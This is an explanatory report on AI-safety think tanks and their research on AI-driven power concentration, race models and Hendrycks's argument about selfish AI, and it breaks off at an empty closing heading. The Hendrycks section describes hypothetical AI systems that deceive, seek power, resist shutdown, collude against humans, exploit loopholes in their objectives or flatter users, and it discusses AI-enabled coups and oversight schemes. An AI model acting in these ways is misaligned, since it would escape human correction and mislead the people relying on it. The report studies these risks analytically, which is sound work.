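# Safety nonprofits and think tanks on AI-driven power shifts and societal transition, 2018 to 2026

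## The organisations and the questions they ask

Since 2018, a small set of nonprofits and think tanks has studied how advanced AI could change who controls economies, armies and governments. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, and firms have needed workers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI systems come to do most of that work, that power may weaken. These organisations also study the wider problem of how societies could get through such a change in an orderly way.

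Five organisations matter most here: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Forethought and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). Several of them worry most about extreme power concentration, in which one actor or a very small group gains power over most people, who can then no longer contest or reverse it. The five approach this outcome from different starting points, and some write much less about it than others.

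### Five organisations

GovAI is the oldest of these organisations. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Oxford, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on long-run risks. GovAI also traces its origins to a Yale research group from 2016, which is why its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it was founded ten years ago. It left Oxford in 2021 under what it called temporary fiscal sponsorship by the Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity that provided its legal and financial structure. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.) GovAI's first full year as an independent organisation was 2025, when it spent $11.9 million, almost double the year before.

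The organisation says it focuses on the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security. It also supports work on other risks, including inequality and unaccountable decisions by companies. For 2026 it planned to add research on how states use AI, including for military purposes.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, combines research with public campaigning. In *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, CAIS describes its mission as safety research, expanding the field of safety researchers and advocating safety standards. Its 2024 budget was about $7.2 million, according to *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an entry in Impala's commercial database of charities.

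The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) mostly gives grants for research on making AI systems better at cooperating with people and with one another. It is selective about which skills it funds, because an AI system that understands others well can deceive them as well as bargain with them, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. CAIF therefore favours "differential progress", meaning that skills that make people better off across many settings should advance faster than skills that are also useful for manipulating or disempowering others.

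Forethought began in 2024 and works on the most speculative questions of the group. According to its *About us* page, its staff expect that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in a few years. Much of its research is about AI-enabled coups, seizures of state power in which AI systems do the work that once needed many cooperating people.

CLTR works from Whitehall, the seat of British government, and advises officials on extreme risks in general, including pandemics. The examples on its *About* page include AI-driven threats to democracies and a growing handover of important decisions to AI.

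| Organisation | Founded | Country and legal form | Approximate size | Main activity | Power-related question it puts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2018 | US charity with a British subsidiary company; main office in London | 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 | Research, training, policy advice | Who should decide how general-purpose AI is built and released, and under what rules? |
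| CAIS | 2022 (earliest tax filing) | US charity | Budget of about $7.2 million in 2024 | Research, field-building, public advocacy | What does competition between developers, and between states, do to human control? |
| CAIF | 2021; registered as a charity in 2022 | Charitable company, England and Wales | 11 staff; £1.73 million spent in 2024 | Grants | How can AI systems with different owners deal with each other without deceit or coercion? |
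| Forethought | 2024 | Non-profit company, England | 14 staff | Research | Could a small group use AI to seize power? |
| CLTR | By 2022, at first under the name Alpenglow | British non-profit | One grant of £4 million covers three years | Policy advice | How can a government keep hold of the decisions it hands to AI? |

The last column is an interpretation of the five organisations' stated aims and main works. None of them publishes its priorities in this form. The interpretation fits Forethought best and GovAI, whose research ranges from data-centre costs to bioterrorism, least well.

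### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. It could do almost any desk job, unlike a pocket calculator, which can only do arithmetic. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across that same range. It would outperform the best tax lawyer or chemist by roughly as much as a modern chess program outperforms a good club player.

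Structural risk is danger that comes from the incentives and institutions around AI, rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. Hospitals can have the same kind of problem. If a health service rewards its hospitals for treating every patient within four hours of entering the building, some hospitals will leave patients waiting in ambulances outside. The target causes the queue even though no equipment has failed and nobody wishes the patients harm, and replacing a manager will not shorten it.

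Structural risk often comes from a race dynamic, in which each competitor gains by cutting safety although all would prefer that none did. The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Suppose two courier firms in one town can each tell their drivers to keep to the speed limit or to ignore it. The figures below are weekly profits in thousands of pounds, with the first firm's profit first.

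| | Second firm keeps to the limit | Second firm speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps to the limit** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **First firm speeds** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the second firm keeps to the limit, the first earns 8 by speeding and 6 by keeping to the limit. If the second firm speeds, the first earns 3 by speeding and only 1 by keeping to the limit. So the first firm speeds whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both earn 3, when each could have earned 6 if both had kept to the limit. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing only its own conduct.

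Small changes to the payoffs can change the outcome. A fine of more than 2 on speeding makes careful driving the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 3, for example, speeding earns 5 instead of 6 against a careful rival and 0 instead of 1 against a speeding one, so both firms slow down. But somebody must have the authority to levy the fine, and such an authority is easier to find in a town than among rival states. If there is no fine, but customers desert a firm that speeds while its rival does not, the payoff for speeding against a careful rival falls from 8 to 5. Careful driving is then the best reply to careful driving, speeding is still the best reply to speeding, and the game has two equilibria. The firms no longer need an enforcer to drive carefully, only good reason to trust each other. Whether AI developers are in this game or the original one is a question of fact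 that cannot be answered from the model alone.

An equilibrium can be harmless, and it need not last. Driving on the left is an equilibrium because no single driver gains by switching, but Sweden moved all its traffic to the right on one day in 1967. Lock-in is stronger. It is a state of affairs that, once established, lasts a very long time and is hard to undo. The street plan of an old city comes close, because owners replace buildings one at a time and each new one has to fit between its neighbours, so the streets stay where they are for centuries. The fear about AI is that a distribution of power could become similarly lasting and hard to undo.

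The remaining two terms describe different explanations of how humans might lose power. An agent-centric account attributes an AI catastrophe to an identifiable person, group or AI system that seeks power and takes it. A systemic account attributes it to competition and incentives that reduce human influence without anyone intending that result. For example, a town's last bookshop might close because a chain opened next door and sold at a loss until the owner gave up, which is an agent-centric explanation. A systemic explanation would be that residents each ordered a few more books online every year, though they were sorry when the shop closed. A competition authority could have stopped the chain, but it would have had no culprit to pursue in the second case. Forethought's work on coups is mostly agent-centric. The leading systemic account is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly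 lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them.

### Shared people, papers and money

The five organisations have ties to one another. GovAI's research on "cooperative AI" led directly to the creation of CAIF, a $15 million foundation. Giving What We Can's donor profile, *Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, traces the foundation to a single paper by Dafoe. He has been a CAIF trustee since June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees* record, and he also works at Google DeepMind.

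The $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. When GovAI relaunched in 2021, it thanked the same funder for support. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at CAIF's founding donor, Macroscopic, joined CAIF's board of trustees in 2025.

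GovAI and CAIF researchers also write together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists CAIF's research director, Lewis Hammond, first among its 44 authors and GovAI's Alan Chan second. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs CAIF, wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents* with Chan and GovAI's policy director, Markus Anderljung. If GovAI and CAIF publications make the same point about interacting AI systems, the same people may well have written both.

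Forethought is linked to Oxford organisations, including GovAI, through its staff. Stefan Torges, who leads its work on getting ideas adopted, was a GovAI affiliate in 2021. Its director, Max Dalton, was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The Org's *Max Dalton*. The institute was GovAI's original home, and the centre was its later sponsor. GovAI and CLTR are less closely linked, though one of GovAI's visiting scholars left to work at CLTR in 2025.

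Many of these organisations share funders, though they have few staff in common. The most important funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now named Coefficient Giving, which directs much of the wealth of the foundation Good Ventures. By July 2022 it had given GovAI nearly $3 million, according to the EA Forum, and it still funded GovAI in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an August 2024 notice, records a £4 million grant to CLTR and an offer to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. CAIS received $5.16 million from Good Ventures, according to the charity database Cause IQ. A second donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given over $600,000 to GovAI by mid-2022 and over $2.8 million to CLTR, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

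Forethought is a partial exception, because its money is more separate than that of GovAI, CAIS or CLTR. It raised $5.2 million in twelve months from private donors and institutions, according to *Research on how to navigate the transition*, its appeal on the funding site Manifund. Coefficient Giving, an evaluator it shares with those groups, recommends it to other donors, but Good Ventures does not fund it. Forethought's director has said only that it does not fit Good Ventures' "specific preferences at the moment".

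Some of these organisations also have ties to AI companies, which matters in a literature about who might gain too much power. Three of the six trustees on the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) website work at Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and CAIF's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names DeepMind as a partner in its largest research fund. Macroscopic invested early in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 (Peters and Roth, 2023, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*). GovAI and Forethought both advise staff at the leading developers. Such access probably makes an organisation's advice better informed, but it also gives the organisation something to lose by naming a particular company as the danger.

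None of this is evidence that a donor dictated a finding. It is more likely that funders who already believed advanced AI could transform the world looked for researchers who believed it too. The agreement among the five that the subject is important is therefore weak evidence that it is.

A statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much to discount agreement among the organisations. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and every pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is only as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Five sources count as five if their errors are uncorrelated, as two and a half if the correlation is 0.25, and as fewer than two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured *r* for these organisations, so the figures only illustrate how quickly agreement becomes weaker evidence as the correlation rises.

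Endorsements can be less independent than they look. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave Forethought a grant through Manifund and wrote there that he had "not personally engaged much with Forethought's work" and was relying on the good opinion of people he respected. Forethought now uses a sentence of praise from the same comment as a testimonial on its *Donate* page. Forethought also cites the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems. But 80,000 Hours told Forethought that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on that ranking, so the ranking adds little independent support.

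A commenter on the Manifund appeal, signing as Serhat, argued that citations, podcast audiences and influence within one research community do not show that any real-world risk has fallen. He asked what finding would make Forethought conclude that a major part of its agenda was wrong. He also objected that Forethought's model of AI speeding up its own development depends on how much progress extra research effort produces, and that estimates of this for computer vision run from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold that determines whether the model predicts an explosion.

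His objection is strongest against claims about probabilities and priorities, where readers must rely on the author's judgement. It is weaker against a proof or a count of incidents, which an outsider can check without trusting anyone's funders. When these organisations disagree, their common background makes the disagreement more informative, because it rules out the explanation that one side hasn't encountered the other's arguments.

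## 2018 to 2022: GovAI's first agenda and the economics of AI races

When GovAI opened in 2018, hardly anyone studied how governments and firms should handle advanced AI. GovAI (2018) described the field as "in its infancy". Its founder tried to map the whole field in *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), which filled some fifty pages, mostly with questions. He sorted them into three parts by analogy with building a city. Forecasting what AI will be able to do is like knowing the price and strength of steel. Studying the politics of AI is like understanding the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. The third part, which Dafoe called ideal governance, is like drawing up a master plan, and he admitted that it was the least developed.

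### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe named four routes to catastrophe. Rulers could use lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow. AI could give a great power a reason to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until humans could no longer manage it. Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values. Even a world that avoided all of these could suffer what he called value erosion from competition. For example, a country that values its short working week may feel compelled to lengthen it if a neighbour works longer, grows faster and spends the extra income on its army. After enough such concessions, the country would have kept pace but lost what it wanted to protect. In 2023, CAIS restated this worry in evolutionary terms.

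Dafoe's reasoning about inequality was mostly standard economics. A digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best one can serve an entire market, and AI widens the range of products that firms can digitise. AI that replaces workers also shifts income from wages to capital, which is distributed less equally than the ability to earn a wage. Governments could tax the winners, but a country that does so may lose its AI firms to one that does not. Dafoe left open whether AI assets are too tied to their location to move.

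Forethought later built on an idea in Dafoe's discussion of authoritarian rule, that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers and soldiers. The need for that consent has been one check on rulers. AI might also strengthen citizens, for example by letting voters declare that they will back a third party if 40% of the electorate does the same. But Dafoe thought effective mass surveillance was plausible soon and expected good personal AI advisers only at a level of capability close to AGI, which would give rulers their tools before citizens got theirs.

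Dafoe also saw concentrated power as a possible remedy. He thought someone might have to monitor every AI project and be able to shut down dangerous ones, and he accepted that this "may require concentration of power and authority". But he wanted the same institutions to resist totalitarian capture. He asked which arrangement would intrude least on people's freedom but did not answer. He considered domestic politics generally less relevant if AGI came within ten years. Forethought, by contrast, expects a fast transition and still treats coups as its top priority.

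Dafoe warned that competitors in a technology race may trade away transparency and democracy as well as safety. He listed conditions that make an agreement to stop racing more likely. AI meets several of them poorly, because compliance is hard to verify and cheating might quickly bring a decisive advantage. But he noted that China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races, which made an agreement more likely. That point now looks weaker, as Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes a race between the United States and China that is likely to intensify.

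### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse misses some of the danger, because competition can push careful people into dangerous choices. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, such as faking a voice for fraud. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies aimed at a single engineer or culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which covers both how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the way people build and use technology.

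Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest case concerns nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack because it could still retaliate after being hit. If AI analysis of sensor data let a rival locate the submarines and missiles needed for retaliation, even a government with purely defensive aims would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, before those weapons could be destroyed. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely, even if no AI system were used in the fighting. This would involve no malfunction and no obvious misuse, since the rival may have built its sensors for defence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conceded that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen", so the case shows the need for a category of risks that are neither accidents nor misuse, but not how much risk belongs in it.

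As a rough test, they proposed imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If a more patient engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, the first two categories are enough to explain it. If the risk would be about the same whoever was in charge, the cause is structural. They compared this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than which event set off the slide.

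Many real cases are mixed, such as accidents with structural causes. An Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the EA Forum, accepts that the categories overlap, and that a category reserved for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The distinction is therefore more useful for examining the causes of a given harm than for counting harms by type.

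Structural causes are hardest to remove among states, because nobody can fine them the way a town could fine the courier firms. Researchers use formal models of races to study how rivals behave when nobody can compel them.

### A race between two developers

The best-known of these models is older than GovAI and came from the same Oxford institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

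A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two developers, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a developer could gain by abandoning safety altogether, so capability matters a good deal. The outcome depends on what the two developers know.

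Suppose first that neither developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a developer cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The loss is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of all cases when there are *n* teams. Gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). In this example *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both developers are completely safe and the risk of disaster is zero.

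Now both capabilities are public, at 1.5 and 1.1. The weaker developer considers defeat as bad as disaster, so it would drop every precaution if that could win the race, which would give it a score of 1.1. The stronger developer must score at least 1.1 to stay ahead, so its safety level can be at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% probability of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have been completely safe. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk averages 5/12, or about 42%.

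If each developer knows only its own capability, the result lies in between. In this example, each sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker developers take more risk, and the average risk is one in three. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks for this race and two variations, all with *µ* = 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
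|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three developers, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two developers, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The second row shows why more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. The extra risk from cutting safety matters to a developer only if that developer wins. With more rivals, it wins less often, so it expects to lose less by taking the risk, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same. However, extra teams can make the race safer if developers know only their own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting. With *µ* = 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

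The result about information is less robust than the one about enmity. Even in this model, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and *µ* are low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a different model and found that public information is usually safer. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. The case for keeping capabilities secret therefore depends on how decisive a small lead would be, which nobody knows for AI.

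All of these percentages depend on the assumption that safety always slows a developer down. If customers or regulators punish an unsafe product before the race is over, a developer that cuts safety may lose the lead. The model also has a single finish line, and each team chooses its safety level only once, with no chance to wait and learn.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over many periods. Each state can rise through three levels of knowledge. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment is perfectly safe at the third level, which gives both states a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's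 payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, which is always less than 1.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead of the other, and a weaker version, deployed by a state that understands it, causes a disaster 5% of the time. Suppose the most powerful version does so 21% of the time. In the safest equilibrium, both states then wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. The draft's values imply a total risk of about 4% over the whole race. Now suppose researchers reduce the danger of the powerful version to 16%. Below a threshold of about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the total risk rises to about 17%. Further safety improvements lower the total again, but even if the powerful version's risk fell almost to the weaker version's 5%, the total would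 be a little over 5%, still higher than the original 4%.

Economists call this risk compensation. The usual example is a driver who goes faster after fitting better brakes. It can only happen when the danger is keeping states from deploying the most powerful version. If they are hostile enough to deploy it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to increase the risk between mild rivals than between bitter ones. The result also requires that states know the risks accurately, that they can switch to something less dangerous, and that the improvement applies only to the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues suggested sometimes withholding partial results until the improvement is large, or making the less powerful version better so that states prefer it. They did not conclude that researchers should stop working on safety.

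The draft also bears on a question in Dafoe's agenda, whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. They do in the public version of the 2013 model, but in the newer model the answer depends on the laggard. A hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble on crude technology because that gives it a real chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk. A state that has little chance of success, or that could live with its rival's victory, waits. Helping a laggard could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, and Stafford and colleagues warned against treating their result as a general case for helping laggards.

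In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined a bargain in which the leader in a race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because both sides gain by keeping it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, it works only for certain gaps between leader and laggard.

The most consistent finding across the 2013 and 2022 race models is that lower enmity never increases the risk. In both models, enmity is how bad it is for one competitor when another wins, so anything that makes losing less bad should help.

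### The Windfall Clause

Losing an AI race would do less harm if the winner shared the gains. Dafoe had observed in 2018 that people might agree more readily to redistribute future AI wealth while nobody knew who would own it. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, including Dafoe, turned this into a proposal. An AI firm would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever grew larger than ordinary business success could explain. Signing costs the firm little at the time, because such profits are unlikely, and it may earn goodwill from employees, governments and the public.

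The payments rise in brackets, like an income tax, and the brackets are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Take an illustrative schedule of this kind with a rate of zero on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. If world product is $100 trillion, a firm with an annual profit of $5 trillion would owe:

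| Slice of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $0.1 trillion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $0.9 trillion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Remaining $4 trillion | 20% | $800 billion |
| **Total: $5 trillion** | | **$809 billion** |

That is about 16% of the profit. A firm earning $200 billion would owe only $1 billion, so the clause would have little effect on even a very successful conventional company.

The clause would be hard to enforce. A firm that earns a twentieth of the world's output can hire more lawyers than anyone who sues it, and it may be able to move to a friendlier country. It could also book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed, or reinvest so heavily that it reports little profit. Careful drafting can close some of these loopholes, but a contract depends on a court whose orders the firm will obey. A government strong enough to enforce the clause could probably tax the firm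 instead. The clause has a clearer advantage over a tax in helping people abroad, because tax revenue goes mainly to the countries where the firm operates, while the clause can direct money to beneficiaries anywhere.

Signing the clause could also make it harder for a firm to raise money. The firm gives up part of its best possible outcome, so investors betting on that outcome may prefer a competitor that has not signed. If that funding affects who wins, the clause makes it more likely that the winner will be a firm that has not signed. Leading developers could avoid this by signing together, but each has a reason to let the others go first, as in the courier firms' dilemma.

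It is also unclear how far the clause would reduce enmity. It would help with rivals who mainly fear missing out on the money, provided they or people they care about are among the beneficiaries. A government that fears domination by a foreign power would be just as afraid even if the winner gave generously to charity. After paying, the firm in the example would still have almost $4.2 trillion and full control of the AI that earned it.

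## 2023: CAIS's argument that competition selects for selfish AI

The race models of 2013 and 2022 end when somebody deploys a powerful AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, CAIS's director, Hendrycks (2023), described a race that doesn't end, in which firms and armies keep replacing their AI systems with more competitive ones. He argued that this process would work like evolution, and that the AI systems that spread furthest would tend to do so at people's expense, even if nobody designed them to.

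### From variation to loss of control

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to things people make. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Chrome added features that users liked, its rivals imitated it, and Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and unstable, died out.

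AI systems will probably meet all three conditions. They will vary because a bank, an army and a private person want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors because developers reuse code, data and designs, and new systems can learn by imitating old ones. They will spread at different rates because customers prefer accurate, cheap systems. Such preferences are a selection pressure, meaning anything that makes AI systems with certain traits spread or survive more than others.

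Some of the traits that help a system spread are bad for its users. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. And a company will find it much harder to switch off a system that runs half its daily business than one it relies on less.

If one developer supplied everybody, AI systems might not vary enough for selection to act on them. Hendrycks imagined a trustworthy lab that develops human-level AI first and sells it so cheaply that nobody builds a rival. The lab's intentions would then shape all AI. He thought this scenario highly improbable. It would also give one company enormous power, which is close to the outcome that Forethought fears most.

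Developers could resist selection by insisting on safe designs, but Hendrycks expected competition to weaken that resistance. He drew his evidence from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned to play much better by playing against itself, but its reasoning was far harder to follow. Large language models then acquired skills that their developers had not anticipated, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because customers have little use for a system that ignores their instructions, even if they are willing to use one they don't understand.

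Competition also encourages people to hand over decisions to AI. In Hendrycks's story, a company's AI writes advertisements for a year without a serious mistake, so the company stops checking them. Later the company gives the AI vaguer goals, access to a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that keep checking are slower and lose business. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it does better whenever it can cheat unnoticed.

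Hendrycks called the resulting traits selfish. In his usage, selfish behaviour helps an individual or its close copies spread, often at the expense of others, and it requires no bad intention. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. Evolution has also produced a good deal of altruism, but he thought the usual reasons for it would not protect humans from AI:

- Animals return favours when they expect to need each other again, but a much more capable AI might need nothing that humans can offer.
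- Animals help their relatives, but AI systems resemble one another far more than they resemble people, so they would favour each other.
- Cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, but a group made up only of AI systems might beat a group that includes slower humans.
- Intelligent beings might discover moral truths, but those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AI would have to act on them.

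Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. His definition covers an AI that puts people out of work, and one that helps design a better but less intelligible successor. Successful AI systems will plausibly be selfish in this sense, but loss of control does not follow. The power loom was selfish by this definition, because it put people out of work, but it could not resist being switched off. For his argument to establish loss of control, Hendrycks needs selection to favour a narrower set of traits, such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

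If it does, people lose control gradually. AI systems become part of power grids and financial markets, or their users grow too fond of them to delete them. They also begin to design their own successors, so human intentions count for less in each generation. Eventually, a system that values anything besides its own spread loses to one that values only that. This is Dafoe's worry about value erosion, applied to machines instead of countries. Hendrycks was sure there would be some selection pressure but unsure how strong it would be, since that would depend on how quickly AI systems adapt, how many kinds there are and how fiercely their owners compete.

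### Proposed countermeasures

Hendrycks proposed several safeguards because he did not think any single one would be enough. He hoped each would cover some of the others' weaknesses.

Developers could train AI systems on better objectives. One proposal is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for different moral theories, gives each theory seats according to how likely people think it is to be true, and acts on the bargain the delegates reach. But AI systems often find loopholes in their objectives. In a boat-racing game, one learned to circle through the same three targets for points and never finished the course.

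Other safeguards work inside the system. An artificial conscience is a separate module that checks each action an AI is considering and blocks immoral ones. Researchers could also inspect a neural network for signs of deception, perhaps with the help of other networks. But even an honest AI could mislead people if it believed a dangerous plan was safe.

Hendrycks also wanted institutions that could restrain AI systems from outside. He suggested an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans that would police other AI systems. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the coalition's AI systems colluded against people. He asked governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and to give AI systems no legal rights for several decades, because rights would make dangerous systems harder to remove.

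His last proposal was that companies and states cooperate closely enough to end the competition. This would remove the cause of the problem, whereas the other safeguards have to work against constant commercial and military pressure. It is also the hardest proposal to achieve, for the same reason that the courier firms could not agree to slow down.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks supported his argument with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

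Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves in the next generation, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first part measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how far copies differ from their originals, weighted by the number of copies each individual leaves.

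Suppose half of all AI systems cut corners on safety and leave 1.2 copies each, while the careful half leave 1.0 each. These figures are invented, and Hendrycks's paper contains no such calculation. Let *z* be 1 for a system that cuts corners and 0 for a careful one. The average of *z* is then the share of systems that cut corners.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies | 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 | 1.1 |
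| Covariance | 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Change from selection | 0.05 / 1.1 | +4.5 points |
| Change if developers correct 10% of corner-cutting copies | 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) / 1.1 | −5.5 points |

With selection alone, the share of corner-cutters rises from 50% to 54.5% in one generation and would reach about 86% after ten. If developers correct a tenth of the corner-cutting copies each generation, the share falls to 49.1% after one generation and eventually settles at 40%. To drive it towards zero, they would have to correct at least one in six of these copies each generation.

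Hendrycks mentioned the equation to show that evolution does not depend on biology, and he wrote that it formally justifies the three conditions, but he never wrote it out or estimated either part. The equation is true of any population by definition, so it cannot show that selfish AI will spread. That depends on whether selfish systems leave more copies and on how much developers correct them. The main criticisms of Hendrycks concern these two points.

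### Customers and breeders

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so convincing. Cowen reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen asked for an actual model instead of a verbal argument. He also objected to the anecdotes. In one, people in Paris rewarded a dog with steak for saving a child from the Seine, and the dog began pushing children in to rescue them. In another, a colonial bounty on cobras led people to breed them, a story Cowen thought was probably false.

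Cowen wanted the model to include two things. The first was that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Few people want a ruthless assistant, so ruthless systems might leave fewer copies than friendly ones, which would make the covariance in the Price equation negative. The second was the kind of contract economists study for employers who cannot watch their employees. A taxi owner, for example, can rent out a cab for a fixed fee and let the driver keep the fares, which gives the driver a strong reason to work hard. Perhaps people could give AI systems similar incentives, but only if the systems want something people can withhold. Cowen claimed only that his two points would hold for a while.

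In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but objected that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and most have chosen gentle ones. Domesticated animals succeed by suiting their breeders rather than by outcompeting rivals, as wild animals do. AI systems are currently in the same position as domesticated animals, because people choose which ones to develop and release.

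Boudry and Friederich also pointed out that AI develops in ways that weaken natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so features spread between families of systems as well as from parent to offspring. Engineers can also redesign a system completely because they can partly predict what a change will do. In the Price equation, deliberate redesign could make the second part much larger than the first.

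*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and concludes that people need not worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate them, because people select AI for usefulness, which should make it submissive and sycophantic. Hendrycks had also predicted sycophancy, but he thought it dangerous because rewarding a system for agreeing with people teaches it to tell them false things they want to hear.

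### How well Hendrycks can reply

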